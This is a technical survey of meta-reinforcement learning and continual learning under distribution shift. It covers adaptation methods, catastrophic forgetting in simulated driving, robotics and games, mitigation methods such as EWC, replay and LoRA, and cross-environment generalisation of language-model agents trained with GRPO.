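*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) presents MIER, a method that reduces the amount of new data an agent needs by reusing its old data. MIER trains a model to predict the next state and reward from the current state, the action and a task code. On a new task, the agent collects a little experience and adjusts the code by gradient descent until the model's predictions fit that experience. The policy takes the adjusted code as input.

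If the task is very unfamiliar, the policy may be unable to use that code, so MIER continues training it on relabelled experience. It takes a state from an old task, chooses an action with the current policy and uses the adapted model to predict the next state and reward. A state recorded on a city street can become an example of braking on gravel. The model predicts only one step ahead, so its errors don't compound over a long sequence of predictions. MIER also holds out some of the new data and uses the model's predictions only if the model is accurate enough on that data.

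In one test, a simulated robot trained to run at up to 1.5 metres per second and then had to run at 2.5 to 3. In another, a four-legged robot trained to walk in directions covering three quarters of a circle and was tested on the remaining quarter. MIER outperformed PEARL and MAML on both, adapting with only one or two episodes' worth of new data. Its performance still fell as the test tasks moved further from the training tasks.

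Relabelling would probably help less in the move from city to country. It can change what happens after an action, but an agent also needs practice in the states it will meet in the country, and the old data contain no country lanes.

### Preparing for larger shifts

Another approach, used by Lee and Chung, is to make training tasks more varied by blending the codes of real tasks into imaginary ones. For example, blending "go east" and "go north" might produce "go northeast". Their agent reached an average of 19 of the 27 test goals in the grid. In a second grid, which had test goals both among and beyond the training goals, settings that pushed the blends further outward improved returns on the outer goals but lowered them on the inner ones.

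An agent that prepares for a wider range of tasks may take longer to adapt to the common ones. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) analyses this trade-off for an agent that explores until it finds a goal. If each exploratory trip reaches the goal with probability d, the agent needs 1/d trips on average.

Suppose that 95% of addresses are in the city and 5% in the country, and that the agent can search only one of the two on each trip. If it searches the city with probability d, the average number of trips is

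0.95/d + 0.05/(1 − d)

The average number of trips is lowest when d is about 0.81. The agent then needs an average of 1.2 trips to find a city address and 5.4 to find a country one. An agent that prepares for the worst possible mix chooses d = 0.5 and averages 2 trips for either kind of address. On the original mix, that is 2 trips instead of 1.4. If training includes no country addresses, the best choice is d = 1, and the agent never finds a country address.

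Since nobody knows in advance how large the shift will be, Ajay and colleagues' method, DiAMetR, trains several policies, each for a different size of shift. For each policy, an adversary puts more weight on tasks the policy adapts to poorly, while a limit on KL divergence keeps the new mix of tasks within a set distance of the original. Once deployed, DiAMetR uses Thompson sampling to try the policies and gradually favor those that get more reward.

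In four simulated problems, including navigation in wind, DiAMetR matched or outperformed RL², VariBAD and a third method on shifted tasks, and its advantage grew with the size of the shift. It also did at least as well as they did on the original mix of tasks. DiAMetR had 250 trials on tasks from the shifted distribution to choose a policy, and each trial could contain several episodes. The comparison was reasonably fair because the other methods received 250 trials of further training, but a car could not safely make that many attempts on real roads.

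Giving hard tasks extra weight also helps only if training includes some. An adversary can raise the share of country tasks for an agent that does 5% of its training there, but it has nothing to reweight if the agent trains only in cities. DiAMetR handles the cities-only case by learning a model of the training tasks and generating new ones from it, which works only if the model can produce tasks close enough to those in the country.

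### Giving the network value estimates

*RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) combines RL² with ordinary reinforcement learning. On each new task, a separate routine starts from scratch, records what each action leads to and estimates how much future reward to expect from it. The main network receives these estimates and the number of times it has tried each action, along with its usual history. With enough data, the estimates become accurate on any task with a manageable number of states, even one unlike the training tasks. The network can therefore rely on what it learned in training early in a trial and on the estimates later.

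The study tested RL³ and RL² on grids of 13 by 13 squares with obstacles, slippery tiles and deadly traps. On new grids of the kind used in training, RL³ scored 902 and RL² scored 584. With more traps, the scores fell to 647 and 283, and with goals only in the corners, they fell to 508 and 319. RL³ scored higher on all three kinds of grid, but it didn't always cope better with the shift. It lost fewer points than RL² when traps became more common (255 against 301), but more when goals moved to the corners (394 against 265). The study included no specialists, so the results don't show how much of each loss was due to a harder task.

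RL³ scored only slightly higher than RL² in simpler tests, probably because the trials were too short for its estimates to become accurate. On shifted bandit problems with five actions, it scored 435, compared with 430 for RL². RL³ keeps a table of states, so applying it to camera images would require some way of grouping the images.

### Results from 2026

More recent methods do well on unfamiliar tasks that lie between familiar ones, and less well on tasks outside the familiar range. Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on recorded data. Their encoder learns task codes that help predict several steps ahead. The walker robot, for example, trained in three separate speed ranges and then had to move at speeds between them. In other tests, both the required speed and the length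 of a body part were slightly outside the training range. The table shows average returns when the agent had to infer the task as it went along.

| Robot and what varied | Unfamiliar values | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | Between training values | 706 | 756 |
| Finger, speed | Between training values | 943 | 948 |
| Walker, speed | Between training values | 786 | 773 |
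| Cheetah, length and speed | Outside training values | 935 | 866 |
| Finger, length and speed | Outside training values | 972 | 887 |
| Walker, length and speed | Outside training values | 937 | 788 |

The agents' returns barely fell at values between those used in training, but fell 7% to 16% at values outside that range. Some of that drop may be due to harder tasks. The pattern also has exceptions, such as a slight rise in returns when a hopping robot was heavier or lighter than any in training.

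Nakhaei and colleagues also extended the simulation lemma to separate three sources of error: compressing the observations, mistakes in the learned model, and using an inferred task code instead of the task's true identity. The task code was the largest source of error in most experiments. They estimated these errors during training, so the estimates don't show how much worse the code becomes on an unfamiliar task.

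Entirely new kinds of task are much harder. Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Each kind of task is a family in which the positions of objects and goals vary. In the ML10 test, agents train on 10 families and are then tested on 5 others, while ML45 has 45 training families. Nakhaei and colleagues' best method succeeded in 83.5% of attempts on the ML10 training families but only 15.0% on the unseen ones. On ML45, the figures were 58.7% and 24.0%. Training on more families therefore seems to help with new ones, even though the agent does worse on the families it trained on.

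*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 50% on the unseen families of both tests. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Nakhaei and colleagues, because METTA's agents could see the goal's position and learned by trial and error instead of from recordings. METTA outperformed other methods tested under the same conditions by up to about 40 percentage points.

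METTA's memory is a small network that learns during each episode. At every step, it takes a gradient step on a prediction task built from the agent's own experience. The system also stores a summary of each finished episode for use in later ones. When Najar and colleagues switched off the learning during episodes, success fell sharply in mazes with sparse rewards but changed little on ML10, so this learning cannot explain most of the success on unseen families.

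More likely, the agent recognized similarities between task families, since its internal summaries of the unseen tasks lay close to those of related training tasks. Mapping an unfamiliar task to a familiar one can therefore help when the same movements work in both. For example, it could help on a country road that needs much the same driving as a quiet suburb, but not at a junction where the right action is reversed.

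### Effects on the next familiar task

After a country trip, the effect on the next city trip depends on what the agent keeps. The usual designs discard most of what they learned about the previous task:

| Method | What changes during a task | What happens at the next task |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | Hidden state | The hidden state starts afresh |
| MAML | Weights | The agent returns to the starting weights θ |
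| PEARL | Task code | The encoder infers a new code |
| RL³ | History, value estimates and action counts | All start afresh |
| METTA | Memory network and episode summaries | Both start afresh |

With these resets, failed country trips can't make the agent worse in the city. The experiments described above measured how well agents adapted to unfamiliar tasks. They didn't measure how well the agents did on a familiar task afterwards, so they provide no direct evidence about regression.

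If an agent instead keeps its memory when the task changes, its earlier experience could affect it for some time. PEARL and VariBAD assume that the task stays the same while they collect evidence. Suppose an agent makes ten observations in the country, each twice as likely there as in the city. They multiply the odds in favor of the country by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. When the agent returns to the city, it needs ten equally strong observations in favor of the city to cancel them. A simpler version of METTA keeps a running average of episode summaries. If each update retained 90% of the old average, country episodes could still make up 35% of it after ten city episodes.

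DiAMetR keeps adding to its record of which policies earn the most reward from task to task, because Ajay and colleagues assume that the new mix of tasks stays fixed. In the two-place example, after a long period in the country, it may have settled on a policy built for large shifts. Back in the city, that policy would need 2 trips to find an address instead of 1.2, until further city trips changed the choice. The original city policy remains in the set, so the agent has not lost the skill.

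Carrying over changed weights is riskier. MIER's relabelled data would not protect city skills as replay does, because it pairs old city states with country outcomes. The policy takes a task code as input, which may keep city and country behavior partly separate, but both depend on the same weights.

The closest measurement comes from Xiong and colleagues, who let RL² and VariBAD update their weights on familiar tasks. VariBAD's performance dipped on some of them, especially in sparse navigation. The agents had not first adapted to an unfamiliar task, so the dip shows the effect of unnecessary updates, not of adapting to an unfamiliar task and then returning to familiar ones. Leaving updates on all the time can therefore reduce performance, while turning them on only when needed requires a way to detect unfamiliar tasks.

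Resets raise the same difficulty when the agent gets no signal that the task has changed. To measure the harm directly, an experimenter could let an agent adapt to the country and then make two copies of it. One would start the next city task with its memory and weights reset, and the other would keep them. Any reliable difference between their city scores would be the effect of what the second copy kept.

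## Continued training in simulated driving, robotics and games

To measure regression from further training, experimenters train an agent on task A until it does well, train it on task B, and then test it on A again. Longer versions use a sequence of tasks and retest the agent on all of them along the way.

The test represents an agent that keeps learning after it is deployed. A delivery robot that moves from downtown to farmland, for example, would update its weights on recent experience and get little practice at the old task.

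The test usually switches tasks suddenly and completely, while a car in real use would still make some city trips and could relearn from them. Real tasks also often arrive without boundaries or labels, as *ARROW* (2026) notes, so the agent may get no signal that anything has changed. Retesting is harder in real use too. *CIDER* (2026), which concerns learning on physical robots, assumes that a robot cannot return to a scenario it has finished and can keep only limited data from it. The size of the loss in the test also depends on how long the experimenter trains the agent on B. The test can therefore show that an agent is prone to forgetting, but not how much a particular car would forget in a month.

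### Four parking layouts in sequence

Nolle and colleagues used this design in their parking study. The agent steers a simulated car into a marked space, and an episode ends when it parks, crashes or runs out of time. The four layouts differ only in the angle of the spaces: perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel. Agents trained for 500,000 steps on each layout in that order. The researchers tuned the reward and the training settings on perpendicular parking alone, as a developer would if they didn't know which tasks would come later.

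The three algorithms compared learn from different data. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from episodes its current policy has just produced and then discards them. SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and keeps learning from samples of them. Drama is model-based, meaning it learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent on experience that the model simulates.

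PPO and Drama lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after the switch to diagonal spaces. SAC kept the skill for about another 750,000 steps and began to lose it around step 1.25 million. Its buffer held the most recent million steps, so until step 1 million it still contained all the perpendicular data, and SAC was in effect training on both layouts. New data then replaced the oldest, and perpendicular parking made up only a quarter of the buffer by step 1.25 million and none of it by step 1.5 million.

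Replay therefore delayed the forgetting but did not prevent it. *CRoSS* (2026) reports the same pattern for a DQN agent on a series of simulated reaching tasks. Buffers of 10,000 and 20,000 experiences preserved performance slightly longer than a buffer of 5,000, but performance declined with all three.

PPO's backward transfer of −0.904 measures regression, its loss of performance on old layouts after learning new ones. The study's forward transfer score is closer to a measure of failure on new tasks. It is the agent's success on each layout just before it trains there, minus the success of an untrained network. PPO scored 0.058, so after learning one layout it was only about six percentage points better at the next than a network with random weights, although the layouts differ only in an angle.

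Nolle and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the agents forgot because their networks were too small to hold four skills. They trained further agents for 2 million steps in total, choosing a layout at random for each episode, so each layout got the same average amount of practice as before. These agents reached success rates similar to those of agents trained on a single layout, so the forgetting came from the order of training. Interleaving tasks is a useful control, but it requires access to all of them from the start, so it does not help with unforeseen tasks.

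Reversing the order again caused forgetting. Agents that began with parallel parking also did worse later on the other layouts than agents trained on each of those layouts alone. Nolle and colleagues suggest that the first task left a bias that made later learning harder, which is a loss of the ability to learn rather than of an existing skill.

### Why parallel parking went badly

Parallel parking differs most from the other three tasks because it needs more manoeuvring. All three algorithms struggled with it even when it was the only task, so neither forgetting nor unfamiliarity can be the whole explanation. Training PPO for longer or retuning its settings did not solve the problem.

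The main cause was the reward, which depended partly on the difference between the car's heading and the target heading. A car that was neatly parked but facing the other way scored badly and had to turn 180 degrees. After the researchers changed the reward to treat both directions alike, the agent learned only to stop beside the space. It learned to park only after they also retuned the settings, including the learning rate and the amount of data per update.

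Choices that suited the first task had made the last one much harder to learn. A driving agent trained in a city could have the same problem when it continues training in the country. If its reward includes a penalty for leaving the lane, it may never learn to pull onto the verge of a single-track road to let another car pass.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Replay suits PPO poorly because older policies produced the stored episodes, so updates based on them may not improve the current policy. Nolle and colleagues instead tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC). *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced EWC, which keeps the weights that mattered most for the old task close to their old values and lets the others change.

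The method starts from the idea that training looks for the most probable weights θ given the data. If the data for tasks A and B are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is −L_B(θ), where L_B is the loss on task B. The last term doesn't depend on θ. Everything the network has learned from task A is in the middle term, which is too complicated to compute exactly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centered on θ*, the weights at the end of training on A, with a separate width for each weight:

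log p(θ | A) ≈ constant − ½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Maximising the probability is then the same as minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

F_i, which comes from the Fisher information, is the average squared slope of the log probability of the network's output with respect to weight i. It is large when a small change in that weight would change the output a lot. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

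The earlier two-weight model shows how this can work. The city input was (1, 0), so the second weight doesn't affect the city output and its F is zero. Ordinary country training at an angle of 45 degrees moved the weights from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), which spoiled the city output. With the penalty, training ends at (1, 1), which solves both tasks. In a real network, however, most weights matter at least slightly to both tasks, and F describes the network only near θ*.

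Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games, with DQN agents that returned to each game several times. Each game was worth up to 1 point, for human-level play. Agents trained in the ordinary way never scored above 1 point in total, while agents with EWC learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks. Besides the EWC penalty, these agents had a separate replay buffer for each game, a few game-specific parameters and a module that identified the game being played. The researchers also found that F was an imperfect estimate of importance, because changes to the network that should have been harmless according to F still lowered the score.

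In the parking study, EWC helped PPO only a little. The best of five settings raised backward transfer from −0.904 to −0.764, so success on earlier layouts still fell by an average of 76 percentage points. Making the penalty ten times stronger did not reduce forgetting and halved forward transfer from 0.062 to 0.031. Nolle and colleagues note that other researchers have also had trouble finding a penalty strong enough to protect old skills but weak enough to allow new ones.

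### Losing a skill before it is needed

Forgetting can also hurt an agent on the new task itself, if a late stage of that task requires an old skill. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* divides a task's states into close ones, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it reaches only by getting through the close ones.

In a state coverage gap, the agent's earlier training covered mainly the far states. The paper's example is a robot arm that can pick up an object and put it down but has never opened a drawer. Its new task is to open a drawer and then move an object. While the arm learns to open the drawer, it never reaches the object, and the updates damage its ability to handle one. By the time it can open the drawer, it has lost that ability and struggles to regain it.

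In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert and performs fairly well in both close and far states. Its small errors compound, so at first it seldom reaches the far states. Training then corrects its behavior in the close states but damages it in the far ones.

The researchers tested three cases:

- NetHack is a game of randomly generated dungeons. The agent had learned by copying a rule-based program over 115 billion steps and scored just over 5,000 points, but it rarely left the first level. This is an imperfect cloning gap. Ordinary further training with a version of PPO made the agent worse, and it did not recover. With a method that preserved its old behavior, it scored over 10,000.
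- In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with a series of dangerous rooms, the agent had trained only from Room 7 onward and then had to play from the beginning. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably during ordinary training. The rate began to rise again once the agent reached that room, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level.
- A simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. It had already mastered the last two stages. Ordinary training with SAC did no better than starting from scratch, while the best method completed all four stages 80% of the time.

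A policy can fail completely at a task after only partly degrading. On the last stage, after 100,000 steps, the robot arm's policy still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions, but its success rate had fallen to zero.

These experiments measured how well agents learned a new task, and the researchers weren't trying to preserve performance on the old one. The separate tests of Room 7 and the later robot stages still show regression directly, because the agents had mastered both beforehand.

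Two of the protective methods penalize the agent for moving away from the old policy, as measured by KL divergence. They differ only in that behavioral cloning measures this on states stored from the earlier training, while kickstarting uses the states the agent visits now. Kickstarting scored highest in NetHack, probably because the old policy was a reasonable guide in the states the agent was visiting. It failed completely in the other two cases because it made the agent copy the old policy in opening states which that policy had never learned to handle. Behavioral cloning worked best in those cases. EWC was better than ordinary training in all three, but consistently worse than the best alternatives.

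Cloning protects old behavior only if the old data are still available. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) studied agents that learn first from recordings and then from their own experience, without keeping the recordings. Agents that kept cloning in the second phase lost the variety of behavior they had started with, explored less and fell into repetitive failures.

### Large pretrained robot models

The strongest evidence that forgetting is avoidable comes from *Simple Recipe Works*. It tested vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. The models had already learned from many robot demonstrations. They then trained on one simulated task after another by on-policy reinforcement learning, with no method to protect old skills. Instead of changing the original weights, the researchers used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA,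 which adds a correction to each weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W₀, and only they change during training.

Average forgetting on three sets of tasks was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points, with the negative figure meaning that performance on old tasks improved. Retention remained high over a sequence of 30 tasks. Adding elastic weight consolidation (EWC) mostly hurt performance, and on the first set it reduced final success from 81.2% to 66.1%. A model trained on all the tasks together reached 85.8%.

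The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time. The figures are percentages, except for forgetting, which is in percentage points.

| Version | Final success, trained tasks | Forgetting | Success, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Imitation in place of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small network (12 million parameters) | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
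| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The small network's forgetting score understates how much its performance fell. Its average success on the training tasks dropped 53.7 points from its starting level, but the score excludes most of that loss because it happened before each task counted as learned. Li and colleagues' driving planners had similar hidden losses.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation. They found that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one, measured on the new task. On-policy learning tends to find a solution close to the original policy because it can only reinforce actions the agent already sometimes takes. Imitation can push the agent towards actions it would almost never choose.

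Nolle and colleagues' PPO agent also learned on-policy, yet it forgot nearly everything. The results are consistent if on-policy learning also needs a large pretrained network and LoRA to prevent forgetting, as the table suggests. Forgetting was still only 0.6 points when LoRA's correction matrices were much larger and changed the network in about as many independent directions as full training did, so their small size doesn't fully explain LoRA's contribution. Full training changed some layers far more than others, and the researchers suspect that this overwrote what those layers had learned.

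The models also had advantages that a deployed agent may lack. They were always given a written instruction identifying the task, and on the first set they could already do 57% of what was asked before the sequence began. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) argues that existing tests make such models look more resistant to forgetting than they are. It found severe forgetting in models trained on a series of real-world demonstrations, but those models learned by imitation, which also caused severe forgetting in *Simple Recipe Works*.

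Further reinforcement learning can also make a large driving model worse. *MindDrive* (2025) trained one in simulation and got the best results after two rounds. After more rounds, the model's success rate fell from 55.1% to 45.1%. The paper attributes this to overfitting on recent experience and forgetting what the model had learned about understanding scenes, but the overall success rate isn't enough to tell these two causes apart.

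### What each method keeps and what it costs

Two benchmarks compare the main ways of protecting old skills. In *COOM*, Tomilin, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained SAC agents on sequences of tasks in the 3D game Doom, such as hunting enemies and then collecting health kits. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches the performance of an agent trained on that task alone until it stopped improving. In *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks*, Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas (2025) used sequences of four mazes. Their agents imitated about ten hours of human play, so the maze results show how networks forget navigation skills but involve no learning from reward.

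The Doom columns below cover a sequence of four tasks with different goals. "Learning speed" compares the agent with one that starts each task from scratch, and a negative number means slower learning. The maze column shows the average final success over six sequences.

| Method | Doom: average success | Doom: forgetting | Doom: learning speed | Mazes: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 71% |
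| EWC | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.77 | 73% |
| Replay of all old data | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 84% |
| PackNet (separate weights) | 0.87 | 0.01 | −0.24 | not tested |
| Progressive networks (separate modules) | not tested | not tested | not tested | 93% |

Unlike in the parking study, EWC prevented nearly all forgetting in Doom, but agents trained with it learned new tasks much more slowly. When Tomilin and colleagues weakened EWC's penalty, the agents forgot more and learned no better. The Doom agents were also told which task they were in and had a separate output layer for each one. All the methods did worse with a single output layer.

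In the mazes, EWC barely improved on ordinary training. Kobanda and colleagues point out that penalties on weight changes make it hard to learn different actions for similar states, which is the difficulty at a junction that requires opposite turns in the city and the country. EWC needs no extra computation or memory when the agent runs. During training, it needs a copy of the old weights and an importance value for each one, either for every past task or, in a later version, as a single running total.

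Replay kept old skills without slowing new learning, but keeping all the data from four Doom tasks took 16 times as much memory and nearly twice as long. Tomilin and colleagues did not attempt it with eight tasks. Stored recordings from real users may also raise privacy concerns. A less demanding method kept only some of the old samples and trained the agent to imitate its earlier behavior on them. It scored 0.86 on the same four tasks with no forgetting, and it had the best result of any method on a sequence of eight. *C-NAV* (2025), on agents that search for objects, saves space by storing a selection of the network's internal features instead of full recordings.

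Separate modules preserve old skills most reliably. PackNet freezes the most important weights after each task and reuses the rest, so the network stays the same size but eventually runs out of free weights. Progressive networks add a new module for each task and connect it to all the earlier ones. They scored highest in the mazes, but their memory use grew fastest and they took longer to run.

An agent without task labels might be able to infer which task it is in. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari experiment, an agent with a module that inferred the game from the screen did nearly as well as one given the correct label. But Atari games look quite different from one another, so they are probably easier to tell apart than town and country roads.

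The maze study also included agents that trained on the first maze and then stopped learning. They averaged 61%, compared with 71% for agents that kept training without protection against forgetting, so continued learning usually helped more than the forgetting hurt. In one sequence, however, the agents that stopped learning averaged 65% and the others 35%. That sequence began with mazes whose blocks were too high to jump over and ended with mazes whose blocks the agents could jump over, so the later training may have taught them shortcuts that failed in the earlier mazes.

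## Language-model agents in environments they were not trained on

A language model can also work as an agent. The model receives a text description of the situation and replies with some reasoning and an action, such as a search for "red running shoes". The environment then returns the result as more text. The model is the policy, and the conversation so far is its memory within an episode. Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning helped or harmed the model on unfamiliar tasks by comparing it with the version from before that training.

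### How reinforcement learning trains a language model to act

Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, a stage called pretraining, and then to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning usually comes after that. A common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt i, with reward R_i, gets a score called its advantage:

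A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

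GRPO usually also penalizes the model's KL divergence from a reference copy. The penalty compares the two only on the training tasks, so it does not directly limit how the model's behavior changes in other environments.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An environment can be absent from a language model's reinforcement learning but well covered by its pretraining. A language model that has never driven has still been trained on text about motorways, farm tracks and roundabouts, whereas a driving agent that starts from random weights learns only from its training tasks. A version of the language model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights scored 67 out of 100 in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, before any reinforcement learning there.

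Outsiders seldom know what the pretraining data contain, and a model may have trained on similar tasks even if the test tasks are secret. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report on a newer test described below, gives an example from the foundation's earlier puzzles, which represent colored grids as numbers. The prompt to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think didn't name the puzzles or explain which number stood for which color. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the color code the puzzles use. The foundation concludes that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data, even though the test puzzles themselves were private.

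In the studies below, "unfamiliar" therefore means only that an environment was missing from the reinforcement learning under test.

### Training in one environment and testing in five

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested them in five. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items as in Minecraft. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in BabyAI, it reaches or moves objects on a grid. The environments also differ in their commands and feedback.

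The table shows the average scores, out of 100, of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5. The model attempted each test task eight times.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SearchQA | TextCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.56 | 67.00 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 28.59 |
| ALFWorld | 92.00 | 72.91 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 34.31 |
| BabyAI | 28.13 | 88.79 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 16.75 | 80.33 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 47.07 |
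| TextCraft | 31.50 | 77.95 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 38.30 |
| WebShop | 24.13 | 79.21 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 86.50 |

Training raised scores by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. For a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, the corresponding gains were 51 and 3.3 points. Across both models, scores in unfamiliar environments rose in 28 of 40 comparisons and fell in the other 12.

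The largest gain in an unfamiliar environment was in WebShop after training on SearchQA. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, which returned many irrelevant products. SearchQA taught it to search for the key details and pick out the useful parts of long results, which also helps in WebShop.

Performance on ALFWorld was much harder to improve by training in other environments. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command, so an agent that uses the wrong wording gets no hint about how to correct it. SearchQA is similarly strict and gives little feedback. In SearchQA, an agent trained in ALFWorld kept repeating almost the same search, while one trained in SearchQA refined its queries until it found the answer.

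The types of error also changed in unfamiliar environments. Xi and colleagues used another language model to sort failed attempts by type. In WebShop, contradictions and forgotten steps made up 4.3% of the errors when the agent had trained there and 21.9% when it had trained in other environments.

### From BabyAI to WebShop

Training in BabyAI made the 7-billion-weight model worse at WebShop, lowering its score from 28.59 to 10.25. If the training had simply taught it nothing useful about shopping, the score would have stayed near 28.59. The untrained model, which had never practised in WebShop, was already 57.91 points behind the WebShop specialist's 86.50 for lack of that practice. BabyAI training widened the gap by another 18.34 points.

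A model that scores 28.59 on WebShop has not mastered it, so the fall in its score is not regression in the strict sense. But the cause is the same, because training on one task changed weights that another task depends on. Unlike a robot that starts from random weights, a pretrained model already has some skill in environments it has never seen, and training can reduce that skill.

Xi and colleagues blame the list of available actions that BabyAI shows the agent at every step. They argue that the agent came to depend on the list, reasoned less about long tasks, and then failed to produce valid actions where no list appeared. The transcripts they studied fit this explanation, but they did not test it by training an agent in BabyAI with the list hidden. It also doesn't explain why the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same training.

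The drop is too large to be due to chance in a test of 200 tasks, and it recurred in models that had first been trained in other environments. When Xi and colleagues trained the TextCraft agent further in BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.30 to 23.00, and the ALFWorld agent's score fell from 34.31 to 25.68. The SearchQA agent, which had learned to search well, dropped only from 47.07 to 44.36, and the WebShop agent's score barely changed.

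Training order also affected performance in environments not used in either stage. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.63 on TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.00. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI works well as the first stage because its feedback is detailed, and that SearchQA works well as the second because its rules are strict.

### Which training environments do less harm

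*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that training in one environment nearly always lowered scores in the others. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. At first, the model's scores in WebShop and SciWorld were too close to zero to measure a drop, so the researchers prepared two starting versions. They trained one with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop and the other to imitate recorded attempts from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld.

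The table shows success rates in percent for the version that began with imitation, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting version) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

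All 12 scores outside the training environment fell, by 4.4 points on average. With the other starting version, four of six scores fell. Success dropped most on WebShop after Sokoban training, from 34.4% to 15.0%.

One likely reason these results differ from Xi and colleagues' mostly positive ones is that these starting versions had just learned some of the test environments, so part of the drop resembles ordinary forgetting of recently learned skills. The studies also used different models and training settings, and neither isolates the cause.

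The harm depended on the training environment. Scores in other environments fell by an average of 2.2 points after training in SciWorld, 3.7 after Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues link this ranking to two properties. State information richness is the amount of information in an observation, which they measure by its average length in characters. Planning complexity is the difficulty of making a long plan, which they measure by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps.

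| Environment | Average observation (characters) | Average attempt (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

SciWorld and Sokoban are high on both measures, WebShop has short plans, and ALFWorld has short observations. Realism did not explain the ranking. Training in Sokoban led to a higher SciWorld score (13.0%) than training in ALFWorld (10.0%), even though ALFWorld's household chores are much more like SciWorld's laboratory work than Sokoban's box-pushing is.

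Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, especially when three of them differ by only two steps in average length. Liu and colleagues therefore changed one property directly by adding irrelevant sentences, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the observations in half of the training attempts. They left the rules, goals and rewards unchanged.

The added irrelevant text raised scores outside the training environment in 11 of 15 comparisons, lowered them in three and left one unchanged. For the agent that began with imitation and then trained in WebShop, success in ALFWorld rose from 17.0% to 25.8%. This was the only case in which the score ended above the starting version's, so the text mostly reduced the harm from narrow training and seldom produced a net benefit. It had little effect on performance in the training environment.

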